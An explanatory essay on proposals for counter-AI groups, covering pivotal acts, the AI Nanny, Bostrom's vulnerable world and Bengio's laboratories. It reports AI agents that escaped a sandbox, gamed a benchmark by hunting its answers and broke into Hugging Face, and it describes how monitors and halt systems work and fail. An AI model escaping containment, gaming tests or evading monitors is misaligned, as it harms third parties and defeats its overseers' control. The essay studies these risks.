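# Secret and coordinated groups to stop rogue AI: the proposals and the case against them

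## What a rogue AI is and who could stop one today

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, in ways they did not intend. Fiction and writing on AI safety have long described such systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

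The company that runs such a system is normally responsible for stopping it. Some people concerned about AI think this is not enough and want another party to hold the means to disable AI systems that escape. That party could be a small private group, a company, a dedicated defence body or a state. A counter-AI group is any party that holds the means to disable AI systems it does not own. Some of the proposed groups would work in secret, and some would act without legal authority.

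*Loss of control* is a stronger term than "rogue". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, uses it only for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes an earlier edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", alongside the wording in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The code covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen while the model is still behaving well. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreed one.

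*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the distinction between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. This distinction matters to anyone planning a response, because a counter-AI group can help only if control can still be regained.

Other researchers treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises three bands used by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. "Deviation" is harm below the level of a national disaster, "bounded" loss of control is severe damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent damage. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, uses graded warning levels and expects the onset to be gradual. If it is gradual,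 a group holding an emergency weapon in reserve may never see an obvious moment to use it.

A *kill switch* is a built-in technical means by which an AI system's operator can slow, suspend or shut it down. In July 2026 American developers had no legal duty to keep one, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), which cites the office of Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create the duty. In practice the term covers a collection of tools. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI safety centre at Berkeley, said in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the idea is closer to an aspiration. One commercial product, which Axios described in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. All of these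 tools belong to the system's operator, so a counter-AI group acting from outside would usually not have them.

### Where the system is running

How hard a rogue AI is to stop depends heavily on where it runs and who owns the machines. Three cases need separate treatment.

A rogue AI is easiest to stop when it runs on its developer's own servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." A large public service is somewhat harder to shut down, because it may run in data centres around the world, not all of them under the developer's control. Even so, the developer knows what it is running and can refuse to keep running it. An outsider who attacked the same servers would have less information and do more damage. But the developer may be unwilling to act. Vermeer points out that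 a shutdown loses a company money and sets it back against its competitors, so it has reasons not to use an off switch even where one is easy to build. The natural remedy is for someone with authority over the developer to order the shutdown.

The next case is a copy running on a few known machines outside the developer's control. A thief might have put it there, or the model might have copied itself to rented servers. The developer's kill switch does not reach these machines, but their owner, such as a hosting company, can cut the power or the network connection as easily as the developer could. If defenders know where the system is running, which is Vermeer's condition, the work looks much like ordinary action against cybercrime. Defenders trace the machines, contact whoever controls them, and get a court order if they refuse.

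A system copied across many countries would be harder to stop. Some of the machines' owners would not know that they were hosting it, and some governments might not help. No single operator could switch off all the copies, no court has authority over all the machines, and a copy that the defenders missed could spread again. Vermeer called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". Calls for a counter-AI group are prompted by this case, because the usual method of asking each owner in turn looks too slow. The group would prepare its tools in advance and access other people's machines without waiting for every permission. It is unclear whether any tools could do this. Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents known by September 2026.

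The three cases are easy to tell apart in theory, but a victim may find it hard to do so during an attack, as the best-documented incident so far shows.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran a set of exercises called ExploitGym in a sandbox (a closed environment cut off from the internet), with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. From 8 July, agents running on these models got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. An unreleased research model did most of this, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

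The agents were looking for the answers to the ExploitGym test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it, and they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. In its later technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production workers (the units that process its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, thousands of agents had found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds joined the attack.

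Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The company said it did not know which model was behind the attack. It could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked out of its safeguards, or a freely downloadable one running anywhere. Commercial models were little help in finding out, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs. Hugging Face instead analysed more than 17,000 logged events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

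OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity inside its research network, where agents in further test runs were breaking into the company's own systems. Staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI stopped the tests and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. It ended training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running at low volume.

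Hugging Face removed the agents from its own machines without knowing whose they were. It could not stop the models, which kept running at OpenAI for another week. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it needed no outside help to do so once it understood what was happening.

OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to recognise that its own models were responsible, and there had been warnings well before that. On 27 June an alert led responders to strange behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found a serious compromise of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. The company has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

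The July incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the owner regained control within days and at bearable cost. On Apollo's scale it was probably a deviation. In February the report had judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. The incident does not refute that judgement, though it gives some reason to doubt it.

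Better detection at OpenAI would have helped far more in July than anyone else's ability to attack the agents. Hugging Face had the full logs of the attack and still could not tell where it came from, and a counter-AI group would have had the same problem. If the group had attacked the machines it could see, it would have hit third-party services that the agents were passing through. Supporters of such a group can still fairly say that an owner who is nine days late is a poor last line of defence, and that models with a wider aim than cheating on a test might have used those days to copy themselves elsewhere.

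### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first set of changes on 18 August, when it also announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new rules. Automated monitors watch the models' actions and, where possible, their written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

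This last rule matters most because it changes what happens when people are unsure. In June the staff on duty saw something odd, found no compelling reason to stop, and let the run continue. Under the August rule they would have needed a compelling reason to continue. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

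A real test came within five weeks, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Detection had improved from days to minutes, but stopping the agent was now the weak point. OpenAI paused its most capable models for a second time.

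In November OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A job needs permission each time it uses the model to generate something, and once someone has marked the job as stopped, its next request fails. The delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If the halt system breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request is refused, which is a sensible default because a rogue AI might attack the system.

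Someone still has to notice a rogue AI before it can be stopped. Axios reported that Anthropic tested the monitoring for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A central halt system also works only on its owner's infrastructure. OpenAI is now better equipped to stop a model on its own research servers, but Control Room could do nothing about a copy running on someone else's machines.

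### Four questions for comparing the proposals

Every proposal for stopping rogue AI, including OpenAI's own arrangement, has to answer four questions:

- Who holds the means?
- Who knows of them?
- What triggers their use?
- Who can overrule or undo it?

For OpenAI the answers are fairly clear. The company controls the means of stopping its models and has told the public roughly how they work. The trigger is a serious alert that staff cannot dismiss within half an hour. The power to overrule lies inside the organisation, with its leadership and a safety committee of its parent foundation's board, though in August OpenAI was still working out exactly who may pause a system and who may approve restarting it. Its actions are mostly reversible. It encrypted the research model and locked it away, and could in principle bring it back. A group that wiped strangers' computers to destroy hidden copies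 could not reverse its actions in the same way.

Few proposals call for an actual secret society to hunt rogue AI. Most of the debate concerns related ideas. One is the pivotal act, in which one group, usually the first with a powerful and obedient AI, takes a single large action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. Another is a defence body with a public mandate and secret methods, like those of military cyber units. A third is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance through AI. There are also precedents outside AI, such as volunteers who disabled harmful software on other people's computers without permission. The view opposed to all of these is that the power to stop an AI system should rest on public law alone, with an official who gives the order openly and a company that must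 carry it out.

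## The argument that a small group may have to act alone

People who think a small group may have to act alone usually have a pivotal act in mind. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who defined it narrowly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an event that secures humanity's future, or at least makes a good outcome far more likely.

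Yudkowsky kept the meaning of "pivotal" narrow because he expected people to stretch it. Someone with a grant for AI safety might write about robotic lorries and unemployment, then defend the work by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race. Such work would not count as pivotal. He compared AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) and the black aces are fatal ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is well worth having but not pivotal.

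A pivotal act doesn't have to be violent. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them a century of work on AI safety in under four days. Most of the debate is still about forcible acts, because of the premises people use to argue for them.

### From unsafe AI to stopping everyone else

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason in any field at least as well as people can. The argument for a pivotal act has three premises and a conclusion:

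- An unsafe AGI could kill everyone.
- One safe project does not stop the unsafe ones.
- Institutions will not act in time.
- Therefore whoever is first able to stop the other projects must do so.

Yudkowsky begins his case for the first premise by observing that AI does not stop improving when it reaches human level. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He argues that a system far beyond human ability would need only modest access to the outside world to do great harm. In his usual example, it emails orders to laboratories that make proteins from DNA sequences, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, as a first step towards microscopic machines that kill everyone. In his view, developers can learn from failures with weaker systems, but nobody would survive the first failure with a dangerous one. He would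 have settled for an AGI that could do a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The second premise is that other developers would soon catch up with the leader. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. A careful developer who builds something weak and harmless does not prevent this. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a sponge, which is safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, because weaker and weaker groups would become able to build AGI unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

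*AGI Ruin* devotes less space to the third premise, though Yudkowsky complained that the heads of some large AI projects openly scorned talk of safety. Other defenders of the argument pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In 2022 the world had still not banned this research, even though the danger is easy to understand, scientists had demonstrated it, and there was no great economic pressure to continue. The defenders thought a ban on dangerous AI would be much harder to get, because the hazard is less visible and there is far more money to be made.

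Those who accept all this conclude that a small group may have to act alone while only one developer or a few have AGI. Yudkowsky's well-known example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. He does not advocate this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of how powerful the real act would have to be. Tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world in extremely complex surroundings, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to align (to give aims that its makers can safely live with). He also expected every realistic pivotal act to be outside what people can discuss in polite politics. The GPU example allowed him to discuss the size of the task without proposing a particular way to do it.

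Many people have looked for a gentler act that a weak and harmless AI could perform and that would still stop every other project. Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists, because rival developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. If the act didn't require AI, people could do it today. An AI needed for the act would have to do things no human knows how to do, which would make it dangerous in itself. It would also have to succeed almost at once, because the world would notice the first failed attempts to burn its GPUs.

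Most real proposals for a counter-AI group would not give it the means to carry out a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. A few dozen volunteers with good hacking tools could not do it, and neither could a company whose AI was weak enough to trust. In 2022, Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build a system that was both strong and trustworthy. His argument is about what survival would require, so it does not support a group that lacks the means.

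The pivotal act is also an extreme case on the four questions that apply to every proposal. The first developer with an obedient AGI holds the means and has good reason to tell nobody, since a government that learned of the AGI might seize it. The trigger is having the ability to act, so the developer would act before any rogue AI had appeared. Nobody could overrule the developer, because an act that others could block would not be pivotal.

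### Soares on deciding for everyone else

Critics often ask why a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future of the rest. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, answered in 2022 that he would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He also doubts that a committee would do it well, judging by how committees work today. But he agrees that it would be wrong for a few people to decide directly how the future goes.

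Soares's solution is for the group to first make sure that nobody could destroy the world with AGI, and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. The group would make no lasting decisions of its own in the meantime. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their morals for all time. He says any society, company or government that permanently fixed its present values would do the same kind of damage.

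Soares expects the group to give up its power because he thinks a team able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to understand why they should. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future. These reasons to trust certain people would be stronger if someone outside the group could test them, and nothing in the plan obliges the group to hand over anything. Even during the emergency, the group would be making a large decision about the future, because stopping all other AGI projects and keeping them stopped would require it to control what everyone else does with computers for as long as the danger lasted. Soares's answer also does not solve the separate problem of holding the group to account during that period.

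### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had made a related proposal a decade earlier. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he asked whether people should build a limited AI to keep the planet under control while they worked out how to build a better one. He returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond human intelligence. The paper was partly a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity came in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or their machines had chosen not to pursue it.

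The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to prevent any technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience, it would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI.

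Goertzel also listed five premises. He held that nobody can practicably halt technological progress, and that as it continues, smaller groups with less skill can do greater damage. He expected people to become less and less able to watch for this themselves. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. His fifth premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

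The claim that a Nanny would be easier to build is the weakest of these. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of a fully friendly AI. Yudkowsky's argument about gentle pivotal acts supports the same conclusion. A system able to watch and restrain the whole world would have to be very powerful, even if its makers called it limited.

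Goertzel saw two ways to set up the Nanny. The world's most powerful governments could cooperate more closely, or one party could install it without anyone else's permission. He thought both conceivable. One worry was that the builders would give themselves a secret override. He replied that others would suspect this and might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. Another worry was that someone might find a fatal flaw after the Nanny had taken charge, and his whole answer to that was "Oops." Goertzel openly disliked the scheme, calling it odious in the way that government is odious, and asked for better alternatives. But this does not solve the second problem. If nobody can switch off the Nanny, it will be temporary only if it works as its designers intended.

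### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful version of the general argument for a global preventive power. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

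Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove these materials from the world, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would rediscover it. If even a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, they would ruin civilisation. Bostrom considers it lucky that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

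The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination where vital national interests are at stake.
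- People and states have the usual wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

AI is mainly an example of one kind of vulnerability, in which powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous. Bostrom notes that the leader in a race to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The remedy is an authority that can make states and other powerful bodies cooperate, not surveillance of ordinary citizens. If AGI later became cheap enough for small groups to build, as Yudkowsky expects, the problem would more closely resemble that of easily made bombs, and policing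 would matter too.

Bostrom argues that a general solution needs extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He does not think that stopping all invention or changing human motives would give enough protection. To illustrate the policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feeds, and officers can check them. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. On governance, he allows that a single dominant superpower could, in theory, impose a stabilising scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency.

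The argument depends largely on timing. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and have only partly reduced it, while a new vulnerability might leave them hours or days to respond. Nobody can build a reliable system of control in that time, so one would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Supporters of counter-AI groups want tools ready before an AI escapes for the same reason.

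Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He wants a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and he would like such a system to need permission from several independent parties before it could operate. He accepts that it could help despots protect themselves, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He gives a reason in favour of such powers but expressly leaves open whether the reasons for them outweigh the reasons against. In a reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

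Bostrom's paper supports preparation in advance and, with reservations, a strong public authority, rather than small groups that act alone. His remedy would put an end to such groups, because a state that could stop every small group from carrying out a highly illegal plan could also stop one that meant to break into other people's machines for the good of humanity. He also lists well-meant unilateral action among the hazards, under the name of the unilateralist's curse.

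### Critch's critique

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made the most direct attack on the pivotal act, though he accepted much of the case for it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) addressed people who want one AGI developer to shut down all the others by force. He counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, such as hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. He had heard dozens of people argue for this in and around effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements that did much of the early work on AI safety. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious. As far as he could tell, the leading companies did not share the view.

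Critch argues that an organisation planning to act alone develops problems in the years before it acts. It has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which come to distrust them. Trust inside the organisation also declines as it grows, because the staff no longer all know each other, people leave for rival firms, and a newcomer who questions the plan looks like a possible traitor. If the team does get a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, which is a bad state of mind for making an irreversible decision about the whole world.

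He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. Somebody may have to stop those projects, but he argues it doesn't follow that the developers of the first safe AGI must do it, or must use the AGI to do it. Well before a company builds AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to neutral and influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. He objects that the pivotal-act argument assumes the technologists must do everything themselves, by force, at the last minute.

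Critch separates two ideas that people often confuse. The first is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing one unsafely. He mentions devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and can be deployed widely and quickly. He supports the idea because these devices would do less collateral damage than explosives. The second idea, which he opposes, is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such tools.

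One of his reasons is that invading other people's property to destroy their machines is already dangerous when humans do it. An AGI that did it, or even designed the operation, might also be deceiving its makers or have aims they do not understand.

Critch's other reasons apply even if nobody ever acts. A developer that intends to shut down its rivals turns AGI into a contest that only one side can win, so the others will take more risks to get there first. They will learn of the intention because staff change jobs and talk. They will then have reason to fear being hurt in a raid on their hardware that goes wrong, and frightened competitors take less care. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that the head of such a company would also have to worry that staff willing to break into other firms for the greater good might steal a copy of the AGI and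 use it against the company.

These predictions about behaviour are plausible, but Critch supports them with reasoning, not a study of organisations that tried. They apply most strongly to a company that competes in AI. A counter-AI group with no AI business of its own would not be competing with other developers, but they would still have reason to fear it, and secrecy would probably worsen the distrust inside the group.

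### Whether "humanity should do it" is a plan

Idea A leaves out who would hold the weapons. One reader objected under Critch's first post that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which they are worried and most organisations are not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to do it. On this view, the advocates have considered the public route and think it even less likely to work than their own, so they have not committed a fallacy. The same reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral acts does harm.

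Critch's fuller answer is what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions jointly bring about a change that no single one imposes. His example is an "AI immune system" for the internet, with far better security and a network of emitters that would physically shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies might each design, build or install part of it. Because it would be built in pieces, it would alarm people less than one group's plan to change the whole world at once. He admits coordination would be very hard and does not predict success.

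Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter, with experience in hardware and software, asked what the system would do if it was based in the United States and the rogue AI appeared to be in China or Russia. These are fair questions, and sharing the work among many owners does not answer them. Distribution gives each owner a chance to refuse, which protects against misuse but also causes delay.

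Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, thought that the delay could be fatal. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. He argued that American regulators who held up Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but that the lack of tests did much more harm. A cautious AGI project that has to wait for many partners might likewise lose to a careless one. He welcomed pivotal processes as a further option and objected only to making pivotal acts unmentionable, since humanity might need one. A contributor to the discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* would still drop the term, because it pushes people towards heroic actions, which seldom make complex systems safer.

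A group that acted alone would also struggle to preserve what it achieved. If a team destroyed the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would start to rebuild their chip factories in an angrier and more competitive world. To make the result last, the team would need an AI that could hold off every army on Earth, and would then have to become a world government or win over the existing ones. An AI that could do this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned one, but a pivotal act was attractive because a more limited system would be enough.

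Defenders have suggested ways round the problem, such as mass persuasion by AI, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. But persuasion on that scale is another way of taking over governments, and engineers would probably design chips that the machines did not recognise. Even a brilliant design would also need factories, suppliers and months of testing, and somebody would notice. The objection does not prove that no pivotal act is possible, but it does show that the usual example is only the start of a much longer campaign.

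### The premise that carries the disagreement

Critch and Yudkowsky agree that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that one safe project does not remove the danger. They disagree about whether institutions will act in time. Someone who is sure that governments will do nothing useful can accept all the drawbacks Critch describes and still prefer a desperate act to certain death. But if someone thinks governments have a reasonable chance of acting in time, those drawbacks are a strong reason not to start, because the plan itself makes cooperation less likely.

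The underlying disagreement is about how suddenly the danger will come. If AI becomes catastrophic in one jump, there may be no convincing demonstration beforehand to show Critch's neutral outsiders. A gradual rise in danger would give them repeated warnings. In the comments on Critch's second post, Bensinger expected a jump and guessed that, if anything saves the future, there is a 2–5% chance it will be pivotal processes. His opponent, who expected smoother change, guessed about the same figure for planned pivotal acts.

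The evidence since then gives the pessimists less support than they had in 2022. The escapes of 2026 were the kind of warning Critch had hoped for, with real damage but no catastrophe, and American lawmakers responded by pushing for compulsory kill switches. Such a bill falls far short of a worldwide halt to dangerous projects, so it does not show that institutions will do enough, but it makes it hard to argue that they cannot be persuaded to act at all. By 2026 Yudkowsky himself was arguing for force under law, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that public institutions cannot be persuaded.

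## The argument for a defence body with a public mandate and secret methods

Andrew Critch wanted humanity to have emergency means of stopping an AI, but he did not settle who should hold them. Yoshua Bengio proposed an answer in 2023. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He wanted democratic governments to fund a network of independent laboratories whose only job would be to prepare defences against rogue AI. The laboratories' existence and purpose would be public, but their methods would be secret.

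### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio presented the network as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed. He supported strict regulation, which he thought could lower the risk considerably. But he expected that some countries would have weak rules, companies and armies would cut corners to keep up with competitors, and criminals would ignore the law. Legislators might also act too late. He thought even a small remaining risk justified a further line of defence, because the harm could extend to human extinction. He used "rogue AI" more broadly than most people do, to include a system that a terrorist has given harmful aims, so his laboratories would have human opponents too.

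The laboratories would build powerful AI of their own, because Bengio reasoned that people would need its help to defend against an attacker smarter than they are. He imagined such an attacker running large numbers of fake social media accounts, each studying the person it was trying to influence, and coordinating millions of computer viruses in ways no human team could devise.

Bengio wanted many countries to share the work, partly because computer viruses cross borders and governments would have to cooperate to deploy any defence. He also worried that if one democracy held the strongest AI and then stopped being a democracy, everyone else would be in danger. In a network, the other members would have AI of similar strength. Similarly, if the laboratories had been sharing their progress, a rogue AI that escaped from one of them would face several well-behaved systems at least as capable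 as itself. Finally, he expected the research to go faster if separate groups tried different approaches and compared results.

Bengio ruled out companies because their investors expect growing revenue. A company would hide its discoveries from competitors and might get far ahead of them, creating the single point of failure that the network is meant to avoid. It would also be drawn to AI that can act by itself, which is less safe but has far more commercial uses. A government might use a laboratory's advances against other countries or against its political opponents at home. Bengio therefore wanted non-profit laboratories outside government, funded mostly with public money. Several democracies would negotiate the funding together, and the rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance.

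A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. Bengio wanted to link it to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries did not end up with all the power. He expected the laboratories to share some of their safety methods with every country. He wrote much less about how to handle an actual emergency, and did not explain who would decide that an AI had gone rogue or who could order a laboratory to hold back.

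He was more specific about secrecy in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American president. He asked for open research on AI safety in universities and classified research on countermeasures against rogue AI. The classified laboratories would run much like academic ones but share their results only within the network. They would work closely with the member countries' national security agencies, which know the threats and would help deploy the defences. He suggested "maybe Five Eyes" for the membership, referring to the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

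That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the link to the United Nations. If a few intelligence allies shared classified AI research, China would probably see it as a Western weapons programme, regardless of the laboratories' rules. Bengio did at least put talks with China first among the actions he wanted from the American government.

### What came of the proposal

As far as the public record shows, nobody has built the network. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal funded by private donors. It had about 15 staff and roughly $30 million, enough for some 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*. LawZero (2025) said it was a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressure, the same reason Bengio had given for his network.

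LawZero's aims are different, though. It is developing Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world and answer questions truthfully but not to act in pursuit of goals. One planned use is to oversee AI agents. In July 2026 Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) described LawZero's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a non-agentic AI that would watch other models, judge what they were doing and block them.

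Like OpenAI's Control Room, this kind of guard works only where a model's operator has installed it, so LawZero is not a counter-AI group. It is also a single laboratory, and its launch announcement did not mention classified research.

Governments have since begun to pay for a small piece of the 2023 plan, with two democracies jointly funding an independent laboratory. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will go towards an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio still thinks the problem needs an international answer, and in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) he argued that the world should manage the most powerful AI as a public good.

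### Why the methods would be secret

AI systems learn from published text, so a published plan for catching rogue AI is likely to end up in the training data of the systems it is meant to catch. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make this point in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They observe that developers currently train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and on the public debate about how to counter it. They compare this to "giving an adversary our war plans".

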